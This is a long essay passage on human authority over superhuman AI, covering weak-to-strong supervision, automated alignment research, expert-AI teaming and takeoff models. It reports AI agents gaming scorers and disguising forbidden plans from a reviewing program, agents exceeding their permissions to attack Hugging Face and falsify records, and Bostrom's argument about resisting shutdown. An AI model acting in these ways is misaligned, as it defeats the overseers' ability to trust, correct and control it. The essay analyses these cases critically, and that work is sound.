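This gives some support to Chalmers's view that developers keep partial control over what a system comes to value. They could use such predictions to choose a better training sequence. But companies also train language models in several stages, and often rely on a late stage to instil good conduct. If those models resemble the maze agents, the late stage adds to earlier goals without necessarily replacing them. The mazes were only eight squares by eight, so it is very uncertain whether the resemblance holds.

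### When the judge knows less than the student

Adding levels that separate two goals helps only if somebody knows the right behaviour in them. Anyone can see whether an agent took the coin, but no person could reliably check whether a million lines of complicated code do what the user asked. The code example comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, then at OpenAI. To study the problem before superhuman systems existed, they used a weak model in place of people and a strong model in place of the superhuman system.

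The experiment had three steps. They first trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. Then they trained a much larger model on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find out how well it could have done. The measure is the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) ÷ (ceiling − weak teacher)

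If the weak teacher scores 60, the student 75 and the copy trained on correct answers 90, the result is (75 − 60) ÷ (90 − 60) = 0.5. The result would be 0 if the student only matched its teacher and 1 if it matched the copy trained on correct answers.

Burns and colleagues suggest that a student can score above 0 because it learned the task from its earlier training text, not from its teacher. A large model can already recognize a cheerful film review, for example, and the teacher's labels mostly indicate which of its many abilities to use. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2, which OpenAI had released four years before GPT-4.

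The results were much worse for predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. On this task, the students usually recovered about a tenth of the gap, which would mean a score of 63 in the example above. This was the task closest to teaching a machine what people want, and companies use such predictions as rewards. When the student was far stronger than the teacher, it also improved at first but then, with too much training, got worse as it began to copy the teacher's mistakes.

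One remedy was to reward the student for being confident in its own answers even when they contradicted the labels. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the typical result on language questions from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The method is good for getting facts out of a student that knows more than its teacher, but it is uncomfortable as a model for authority because the student improved by deferring less. Better performance on film reviews is no guide to whose judgement should prevail when a machine confidently disagrees with people about what they should want.

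Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their student models had an advantage, because they were trained on a great deal of text by people who could do these tasks well, whereas no one has written text at a superhuman level. A future model might also imitate human judges more easily than these students imitated a small model, since it would have been trained on so much human behaviour. Calculating the gap also requires a ceiling, which can't be measured without correct answers, so people who really were the weak teacher could not work out how badly they were doing.

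Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, that students often did worse than their weak teachers on data unlike their training data. A student that scored 55 in the earlier example would have a gap recovered of about −0.17. Their remedy combines several weak teachers and learns which to trust, and it beat the alternatives by more than 30% on unfamiliar data. *Trust Functions* (2026) likewise describes confident mistakes by the teacher as especially damaging when the data change. New situations are also where different learned goals lead to different behavior, so supervision tends to weaken when people most need it.

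Supervision can also mean catching a stronger system misbehaving. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) estimated how often a chain of increasingly strong overseers would succeed against a system rated 400 Elo points above the first overseer. The estimates ranged from about 9% in a war game to 52% in a debate, and they fell as the Elo gap grew.

### Machines that work on the problem themselves

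If people cannot supervise strong AI systems well, they might use AI to find better ways to supervise them. Researchers at Anthropic have begun to test this idea, which is close to Good's condition that the machine be docile enough to explain how to control it.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem of weak teachers to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning known methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap on a set of human preferences between chatbot answers. The copies proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared results, and after five more days they reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

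Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the winning method, applied to two new domains, scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming. The second-best method did well on mathematics but made the programming results worse. In a trial on Claude Sonnet 4, a full commercial model, one of the copies' methods produced no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic calls this its most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so the 0.97 method may still be untested at that scale.

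Some of the copies also found ways to score well without solving the problem. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics question was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, bypassing the weak teacher. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries. They could do so because they had designed the test and had the correct answers, advantages people would not have when supervising a superintelligence.

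In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner moved from this stand-in problem to ten faults that companies worry about, including deception, flattery and helping with harmful requests. For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to retrain a small model, with about 30 minutes of training for each attempt. The score was a geometric mean over several tests, so a method that closed 60% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero, rather than the 40% that an ordinary average would give. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test that the copies had never seen.

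Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the faults. The best machine method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't present this as a direct contest. Each person had at most eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing results, while the machine result is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it benefits from luck.

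In the experiment most relevant to the question of authority, Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it raised the model's score on an automated audit of conduct to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The result is impressive for 2,400 training examples, but the early version had already received some alignment training, and the two models were close in ability. Sonnet 5 was also optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the score. The experiment shows that a somewhat weaker system can correct a somewhat stronger one's faults when people already know how to measure them.

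Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a lucky score, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the program that reviewed proposals. The researchers add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that automated alignment research could mislead people even if no machine is trying to deceive them. In their view, the hardest part of alignment research is judging what the results mean, because nobody can safely test a possibly dangerous system by putting it in charge of something important. Human reviewers make systematic mistakes in these judgements, so a research agent trained to win their approval will stop making the errors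 they notice but keep making the ones they miss.

Evidence about a system's goals can look independent when it isn't. Suppose ten tests would each miss a dangerous goal half the time. If their failures are unrelated, the chance that all ten miss it is 1 in 1,024. If the tests share an assumption and always fail together, the chance is 1 in 2. Copies of one model are likely to share assumptions, so a long report of their experiments could make people more confident than the evidence justifies.

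Chen and colleagues accept much of this and limit their claim to measurable faults. The disagreement is about how much of the danger lies outside that limit. Automated researchers could strengthen human authority considerably if most dangerous behaviour resembles known faults. But if the danger lies in a goal that no test reveals, they could produce many reassuring results without reducing it.

### Agents that went beyond their permission

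In July 2026 a large failure of authority occurred outside a laboratory exercise. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, describes how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' computer-security skills and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 joined the attack, although they noted in their recorded reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks.

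According to METR, the agents seem mainly to have wanted to understand how OpenAI's automatic scorer worked. Many had mistakenly been given tasks with no solution and were looking for a way to pass anyway. Some also worked on falsifying the records they expected the scorer to check. The agents showed no evident hostility toward Hugging Face.

The coin example suggests an explanation. "Solve the task" and "get the scorer to record a pass" earn the same reward as long as every task has a solution and the scorer works. On an impossible task, only the second goal can still be achieved. Bowkis and colleagues cite a similar result for another company's model, Claude Opus 4.7, which tried to cheat the tests on impossible programming tasks 45% of the time by default. But nobody has established that OpenAI's training taught the second goal. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent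 root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to find out whether such behaviour comes from particular training runs.

METR's account also has limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could examine and could remove confidential information. They had so many transcripts that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The investigation of a failure of oversight therefore depended on AI agents whose work people could only partly check.

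### Loss of control, or normal technology

The philosopher Nick Bostrom would see the Hugging Face attack as a mild form of a deeper problem. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he argued that a system can achieve almost any final goal more easily if it stays switched on, gathers resources and keeps its goal unchanged. A machine whose only goal was to prove theorems would therefore have a reason to resist being turned off. It would also have a reason to behave well while it was weak. Bostrom called the change in behaviour once it became strong enough a "treacherous turn". Good behaviour in tests would then be poor evidence of obedience, because a disobedient system that was biding its time would also behave well.

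In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares argue that developers grow AI systems through training without understanding them, and that the systems will not end up with the goals they were trained for. They compare training to evolution, which in effect rewarded our ancestors for eating energy-rich food but produced people who enjoy artificial sweeteners. They think developers who failed with a superintelligence would not get a second attempt, and they call for an international halt.

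A serious objection to the comparison with evolution is that developers can examine a system, notice that it runs past the coin, and change the training, whereas evolution has no foresight and no way to inspect its results. The wrong goals found in experiments have also been modest. An agent that learns to go right does not seize resources to make sure it can keep doing so. Yudkowsky can answer that a weak agent has no use for such a plan, so its absence proves little about a strong one. That is true, but his certainty still rests on reasoning that cannot be tested on present systems. The experiments support the claim that learned goals can go wrong unnoticed, but they do not show that disaster is the normal result.

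Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the idea of a contest between humans and a superior mind. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that what matters is power, meaning the ability to change the world, and that people decide how much of it to give a system. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and more and more human work to consist of controlling it. People would use familiar methods such as audits, monitoring, limited permissions and devices that shut a system down when something goes wrong. These methods don't require knowing a machine's true goal, just as a bank can check its cashiers' work by counting the money without knowing their true goals.

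This seems to be the best available account of how most organisations should handle AI now. The Hugging Face attack partly supports it, since stronger isolation might have prevented the attack. But the attack also exposes a weakness in the account, because it happened even though the agents were supposed to have limited permissions, and OpenAI has more expertise and more reason to be careful than most firms that will use such systems. Controls also take time and money. A company whose competitor lets its agents work unsupervised may remove its own controls one at a time, without anyone deciding to give up authority.

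### Staff, mothers and infants

Yann LeCun accepts that machines will become superintelligent but expects people to stay in charge. He often compares future systems to staff who are smarter than their boss, and says he likes working with such people. He thinks the urge to dominate comes from our history as social animals, not from intelligence, and that a machine won't have it unless somebody builds it in. He wants systems designed so that they can only pursue objectives set by people, within fixed guardrails.

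Much of this is plausible, since ministers direct scientists and owners direct engineers without matching their knowledge. But a boss also relies on salaries, courts and the employee's need for a reference, and can ask a second expert to check the first. Copies of the same model might be poor at checking each other. LeCun's guardrails also depend on learning. In the design he published in 2022, some objectives are fixed, but the system learns the model it uses to predict the results of its actions. A fixed rule against injuring people won't help if the learned model fails to predict that a plan will injure someone.

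Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make deep learning possible, doubts that people could keep such a staff under their authority. One of his reasons is that copies of a network can directly share what they learn. Suppose two copies of the earlier cow detector both start with a weight of 0.1. The photograph of the cow would raise the first copy's weight by 0.32, and the photograph of the goat would lower the second's by 0.02. If both adopt the average change, each moves to 0.25 and has learned from a photograph that only the other was trained on. Thousands of copies can do this across billions of weights. A person has to put the same knowledge into sentences, and Hinton estimates that each sentence carries around a hundred bits.

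This kind of sharing can also help people, because a correction to one set of weights reaches every copy. It also requires someone to run the training, and most models people use today don't change their weights during a conversation. The agents in July shared their findings through ordinary messages, and that was enough to outpace the people responsible for them, so Hinton's point about speed holds even without averaged weights.

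At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton said he knew of only one case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, an infant controlling its mother. He therefore proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts instead of trying to keep it submissive. LeCun replied that he had long proposed something similar, in which the most important guardrails were submission to people and empathy.

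The two proposals are less alike than LeCun suggested. An employer can give orders and dismiss people, whereas an infant can only cry, and its mother decides what the crying means and how to respond. Under Hinton's proposal, people would be cared for but have no authority, and unlike infants they would not gain it by growing up. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objected at the same conference that AI should preserve human dignity and agency. Hinton also conceded that he did not know how to build maternal instincts into AI. A system trained to look after a child could instead learn only to stop its crying, because both behaviours usually earn the same reward.

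### Whether a more intelligent machine would be kinder

Humans would need less authority over a superintelligence if its intelligence brought good values with it. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the argument that superintelligence is dangerous depends on assuming it does not. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" provides that assumption by holding that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. This is close to the Humean view that Chalmers prefers to Kant's.

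Müller and Michael Cannon later objected that Bostrom's argument relies on two different notions of intelligence. The prediction that machines will surpass people at everything requires a broad notion, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals and ask whether they are worth pursuing. Ordinary adults have this ability, and a machine that could reason about everything except its own purpose would lack it. But intelligence can serve any goal only if it is defined narrowly, as the ability to find means to a given end. An argument that switches between these notions doesn't work.

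Bostrom's defenders can reply that a superintelligence could reflect on its goal, understand every argument against it and still keep it, as a tobacco executive may understand the medical evidence and still sell cigarettes. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared professors of ethics with other professors on matters such as voting, giving to charity and answering students' emails, and found that the ethicists behaved about the same as the others. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had identified the limits of their task before they ignored them. Neither case shows how a superintelligence would behave, but both count against the idea that knowing a rule is enough to make someone follow it.

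Learning makes the orthogonality thesis less decisive. The thesis is that a highly intelligent machine could have any goal, not that every goal is equally likely. A learning system's goals depend on its examples, its rewards and the order in which it meets them. Intelligence might help the system understand what people meant by this training, but it might equally help it find cases where the reward differs from what they meant.

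A superintelligence's benevolence would not by itself give people authority. A patient is entitled to refuse an operation even when the doctor is right that they should have it. A benevolent superintelligence might respect such a refusal, or it might conclude that people suffer too much from their own decisions and stop asking for their consent.

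## What happened where machines already outperform experts

Go and chess players have lived with superhuman programs for years. Doctors and software developers now work with pattern learners that match them at part of the job or work much faster. Because nobody can observe people living with a superintelligence, these groups' experience is the nearest available evidence on whether people can learn what machines discover and whether they can still check machines' work once they depend on it.

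### What Go professionals learned

After losing to AlphaGo in 2016, Lee Sedol said that its moves had made him wonder whether the moves he knew were the right ones. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, measured whether professionals played better afterwards. They took more than 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021. For each position, they had KataGo, a free superhuman Go program that learned by playing itself, choose its own move and estimate the chance of winning after each choice. The score for a human move is:

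decision quality = 100% − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human's move)

If KataGo's move would give a 52% chance of winning and the player's move 49%, the score is 97%. These scores hardly changed for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017.

The improvement seems to have depended more on access to the programs than on the shock of AlphaGo's victory. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of the effects of AI on elite players, describes work by Choi and colleagues in which the quality of play stayed level until a free program came out in early 2017. Quality then rose by over half a percentage point within a year, and the gain levelled off at about two points, which is considerable because small losses add up over a game. Younger players improved much more than older ones. The review also describes a natural experiment with players in the Korean army, who had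 no access to such a program and did not improve significantly, although their peers did. The army group was probably small, so this is better evidence that access helped than that players without it learned nothing.

Shin and colleagues tested whether players had improved just by memorising the programs' moves, and the results imply that players learned something more general. About 40% of the human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the quality of the other 60% also rose. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that no earlier game contained, yet play also improved between moves 21 and 50. Players also replied better to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line, where a memorised sequence is no longer much use.

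The paper's explanation, that players improved by becoming more original, is less well supported. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence not seen in earlier games. Before superhuman programs appeared, these new moves scored 0.61 percentage points below other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, familiar moves scored 0.60 points higher than before and new moves 1.11 points higher. This nearly closed the gap, but new moves still scored about 0.09 points lower than familiar ones. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused any of the improvement.

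Many of the new ideas came from KataGo, which is also used to score them. The scores measure agreement with KataGo's evaluations, not games won, so a player who learned to favor the same moves as KataGo would score higher even in positions that it evaluates wrongly. This probably matters little for ordinary openings, where KataGo is far stronger than any person.

### Teaching grandmasters a machine's ideas

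Go players worked out for themselves what to learn from the programs. Good had expected a machine with fluent language to teach its instructor directly. AlphaZero has no language, so Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess ideas inside its network and used puzzles to teach them to people, as they report in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

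AlphaZero's network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had considered, and searched for a simple combination of these numbers that was higher all along the preferred line. They treated each such combination as a possible concept. To find concepts that could be taught, they showed examples to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the later version's moves in such positions, then tested whether it chose better moves in new ones. They also required each concept to fit the patterns in AlphaZero's games better than those in human games. The search for teachable concepts and suitable earlier versions removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the comparison with human games removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 2 in 100.

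Four grandmasters then solved puzzles based on 13 of these concepts. The preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each solved a first set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before studying and 24 of 51 (47%) afterwards. Individual gains ranged from 6 to 42 percentage points. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

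In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which tempted the opponent to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance left the opponent's king slightly weaker. Several moves later, that weakness let AlphaZero give up its queen, the most valuable piece, for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost. The grandmaster called the bishop move "clever" after seeing the calculation.

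The study had no comparison group that practised on other difficult puzzles, so some of the gain may have come from learning to expect strange moves, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. They call the result a proof of concept. The researchers also filtered heavily for concepts that were likely to be teachable, so the result reveals little about how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. A grandmaster who had found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle later missed a related idea, rejecting a quiet pawn advance because it seemed to let the opponent keep an extra pawn.

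Even successful teaching did not produce a rule anyone could write down. The grandmasters never received a name or definition for any concept, and Schut and colleagues warn that their own descriptions may not fully capture the ideas. The grandmasters learned from examples, much as the machine had. But they can now judge some of its moves for themselves, when before they could only have accepted that it was usually right.

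AlphaZero's best move may also be a poor choice for a person. Its training did not reward quick wins, so it sometimes takes a long, complicated route to victory. A tired grandmaster with ten minutes left has good reason to choose a simpler position, even if that means giving up a small advantage. Schut and colleagues suggest that such differences in aims and calculating ability explain part of the gap between human and machine play.

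### A superhuman program with a blind spot

People can learn from a machine's mistakes as well as its best moves. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to find weaknesses in the Go program KataGo. They kept KataGo's network fixed, let the attacking program consult it and rewarded the attacker for winning. After training with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, the attacker won 1,007 of 1,052 games against a version of KataGo that they estimate was much stronger than the best human players. When they let KataGo examine ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still won 36 of 50 games.

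The attacker lost to human amateurs, yet it beat KataGo, which beats professionals. It won by steering games into an unusual type of position that KataGo evaluates wrongly. Typically, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate fell only when it was too late, often just one move before the decisive capture, so its confidence gave no warning of the mistake.

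People could use the weakness too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a professional almost certain to beat anyone. Other people have since beaten several other leading programs in the same way.

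KataGo's developers tried to repair the weakness by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions of this type. The original attacker then lost all 50 games against one newer version. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it used a variation of the same strategy to win 47% of 400 games against that version when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level. The researchers had earlier blocked a simpler weakness with a written rule. The rule completely stopped the attacker that exploited it, but they then found this second weakness in the repaired program.

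*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that new attackers still beat KataGo after more than twice as much of this extra training. One attacker used a different kind of strategy to win 91% of games against the strongest network from the end of 2023, although the strategy worked less well when KataGo searched more deeply. A human expert could again reproduce the attacks. Each repair made the known weakness harder to exploit, but the developers still had no good reason to think they had found every weakness.

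This shows that a long record of superhuman results does not rule out an error that a beginner would notice, which matters to anyone who relies on such a system. It does not prove that people will always have a way to beat superior machines. KataGo had been public since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before their program found them. They also needed a fixed copy of KataGo to practise against. They acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, although they chose KataGo because they expected it to be hard to exploit.

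### Doctors with and without the software

Doctors can notice a machine's errors only if they keep the skill it assists. Colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, has become the main test of whether this skill declines. Software marks possible growths on the screen, while the doctor steers the camera and decides what to remove. According to *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, trials have consistently found that the software helps doctors find more adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. It is still unclear whether finding these extra growths, many of them tiny, prevents deaths.

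In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported that doctors working without such software found adenomas less often after they had begun using it than before. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the study, which covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres and 1,443 colonoscopies, all done without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) in the three months before the centres introduced the software, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. In an analysis that adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after the software was introduced.

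Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, said the result surprised him and that he suspected over-reliance on the software, according to Fortune (2025). His explanation is plausible, but the study did not randomly assign doctors or patients, so seasonal changes or a different mix of patients could have caused some of the drop. The patient mix is a particular concern because the centres were using AI for other patients by then, so the people examined without it may have differed from earlier ones.

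A larger trial in Norway did not find the same loss. In Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Such polyps are easier to count than adenomas, which a laboratory has to confirm, but the count depends on the doctor's estimate of size.

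| Doctors | What they found | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland: 19 experienced | At least one adenoma | 28.4% | Not compared | 22.4% |
| Norway: 6 experienced | A polyp of at least 5 mm | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway: 7 less experienced | A polyp of at least 5 mm | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the software, but the table overstates their lasting gain. Some of them did very few examinations in the final phase, and most of those with higher detection rates from the start did more. Even if each doctor's rate had stayed the same, this change would have raised the group's rate from 31.9% to about 35.8%, close to the 36.3% in the table. The software seems to have helped these doctors while it was on without teaching them much. Go professionals could replay a program's moves and check what it would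 do next, but the software only marks where a doctor should look with a box on the screen, without explaining why.

The Norwegian results are fairly good evidence against a large and lasting loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the software was removed were 0.93 times the original odds, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That range excludes a drop as large as the Polish study's estimate of 0.69, though the two studies measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using the software with other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that this difference in timing may explain the disagreement. Skill, or perhaps attention, might fall while people rely on a machine and recover when they have to work without it.

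A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in unaided detection. Doctors who already found many adenomas improved faster. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called it "a reassuring signal". But doctors gain experience over three years, which could hide a loss caused by the software. Even a temporary loss would matter if the software failed and the hospital went ahead with that day's appointments.

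### When a pair beats the better partner

Keeping a skilled person involved does not guarantee that the person improves the result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They compared each pair of a person and an AI system with whichever did better alone. To put different tasks on one scale, they used an effect size called Hedges' g, which is roughly:

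g = (pair's average score − better partner's average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

The average was −0.23 standard deviations. If the better partner scored 80 on a test with a standard deviation of 10, a typical pair would score about 77.7. Pairs usually did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the better partner would have done alone. If a partnership is, as defined earlier, a relation in which results get worse when either side drops out, most of these pairs were not partnerships.

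Adding the AI tended to improve the result when people were better at the task, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better. Pairs of people and AI also did relatively well at creating things such as text or images and relatively badly at making decisions, although few of the experiments involved creation.

Adding a person to an AI system can make the results worse. Suppose a system judges 100 scans as healthy or diseased and gets 90 right. A doctor overrules it on 20 scans, correcting 8 mistakes but introducing 12, so the pair gets only 86 right. The doctor improves the result only by overruling more wrong answers than right ones. This gets harder as the system improves. If the system gets 99 right, a doctor who corrects its one mistake but also overturns two correct answers still makes the result worse.

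People can get better at this if they find out how their decisions turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed 74 studies from a meta-analysis with the same overall finding and reported that most gave participants little chance to learn. Results were somewhat better in studies where participants learned the correct outcomes. AI explanations were associated with better results when people also received this feedback and worse results when they didn't. A plausible reason is that an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, and people who never learn the outcome can't tell which explanations to trust. But these comparisons are between studies, so other differences between the studies could explain the results.

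The experiments used older AI systems, and newer ones are better at many of the same tasks. If the pattern holds, adding a person now makes the average result worse on more tasks. Including a person may sometimes still make sense. A hospital may accept a few more errors to have a doctor who can refuse an absurd recommendation, explain a decision to the patient and take responsibility for it. The effect size measures none of those things. It also can't show who should choose the goal, because every experiment needed a standard for scoring the answers.

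### Reviewers who could not keep up

Reviewers also need time, and Wiener worried that machines would work too fast for humans to criticize them. A version of this problem can now be measured in software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that had set out to double its developers' output. AI came to write about 90% of the pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally check before accepting. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

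For every 100 changes in the earlier period, people reviewed 89 and left 11 unreviewed. At the later rates, there would be 310 changes, of which people would review about 211 and leave 99 unreviewed. Human reviewers were handling more than twice as many changes, but the number they didn't review still rose ninefold. Changes written by AI also took about 20% longer to get from first human review to acceptance, even after the researchers adjusted for the author, the month and the size of the change. Human reviewers had not become faster, and the company kept pace by sending work around them. Late in the study, it began letting some changes through with AI review and automatic approval.

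This was one company under unusual pressure, and the figures do not show whether the changes without human review contained more mistakes. Automated review can also catch errors that people miss. But open-source projects show a similar pattern. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without an explicit review. People who did not own the code they were changing submitted 67.5% of these. Projects approved AI-assisted contributions from developers with little ownership faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. The reverse was true of work written by people alone.

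*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes related findings by other researchers. In 278,790 review conversations, people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. Developers at Google used edits generated by machine learning to address 7.5% of reviewers' comments. This saves time on making corrections, but someone still has to judge whether they are right.

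People lost some control without any of these AI systems having to resist it. Reviewers kept their formal authority but used it on a smaller share of the work. In the earlier table of relations, the company would still count as using a tool, since people set the goals and could stop the system. If automatic approval became normal for most changes, that description would still formally apply long after people had stopped understanding what they were approving.

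### From single tasks to a superintelligence

How well these results apply to superintelligence depends on what caused each one. The problem with code review came from speed, volume and pressure to deliver, and a general superintelligence would probably increase all three. People should also still find it hard to improve on a better partner's decisions, since that depends only on how rarely the partner is wrong and how well a person can tell when it is. Both problems can arise even if the machine has no aims of its own.

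The encouraging results from Go and chess carry over less well to other fields. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* notes that games remain a rare example of machine-discovered strategies shaping how people solve problems. Games make learning unusually easy, because a student can replay any position, try another move and find out quickly whether it works. A government could not replay an economic crisis to learn what a superintelligence had understood about it. Go professionals also had years to learn from programs while the game's rules and goal stayed the same, but their improvement levelled off when they were still far weaker than the machines.

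Go players also lost very little authority when programs surpassed them. A professional tournament exists to find the best human player, so a stronger program does not take anyone's place in it. Most work is not protected in this way. A patient wants the growth found and does not much care who finds it, and a company that needs working software has little reason to reserve the job for people. In those fields, people keep a role only if they add something useful or if laws and customs give them one.

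A superintelligence that could choose its own aims would differ most from the systems in these studies. Schut and colleagues could take ideas from AlphaZero because it had no preference about whether anyone understood its play. Wang and colleagues could search KataGo for weaknesses because a fixed copy could not notice the search or adapt to it. A system with its own aims might teach people willingly, or it might teach only what suited those aims. Unlike any Go program so far, it would also have a reason to hide a weakness if it expected people to use that weakness to stop it.

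## Whether self-improvement widens the gap

Go professionals had years to study superhuman programs, but people would have less time to study a superintelligence if each generation of machines quickly helped build a better one. People adapt to technology slowly, through laws, courts, training and habit. Suppose a legislature needs four years to pass and enforce rules for AI companies. If the best system's abilities double every two years, it will be four times as capable when the rules take effect as when drafting began. If they double every six months, it will be 256 times as capable, and the rules may no longer fit it.

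Writers call a rise in machine intelligence a soft takeoff if it takes decades and a hard takeoff if it is very rapid. Bostrom called a takeoff "fast" if it took minutes, hours or days and "moderate" if it took months or years. According to the philosopher Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was highly likely.

A fast rise in AI capability could also divide people from each other. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that a company with a slight technical lead could soon have far more capable systems than anyone else. Its staff would then relate to AI very differently from everyone else.

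The size of the gap matters as well as how quickly it opens. If a machine improved for a week and stopped slightly above the best human experts, people could still follow its work with some effort. They might not be able to if it improved over a century and went much further, although they would have had time to decide what to do about it.

### A simple growth model

The simplest model treats intelligence as a single number, I, whose growth depends on its current level:

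dI/dt = k × I^r

The left side is the rate at which I rises. The constant k sets the speed at the start, and r determines how strongly extra intelligence speeds up further improvement. Doubling I makes improvement about 1.4 times as fast when r is 0.5, twice as fast when r is 1 and four times as fast when r is 2.

With k = 1 and a starting value of I = 1, the solutions are:

- r = 0.5: 2√I − 2 = t, so I = (1 + t/2)²
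- r = 1: ln I = t, so I = e^t, which is exponential growth
- r = 2: 1 − 1/I = t, so I = 1/(1 − t), which is hyperbolic growth

| Time t | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | Infinite |
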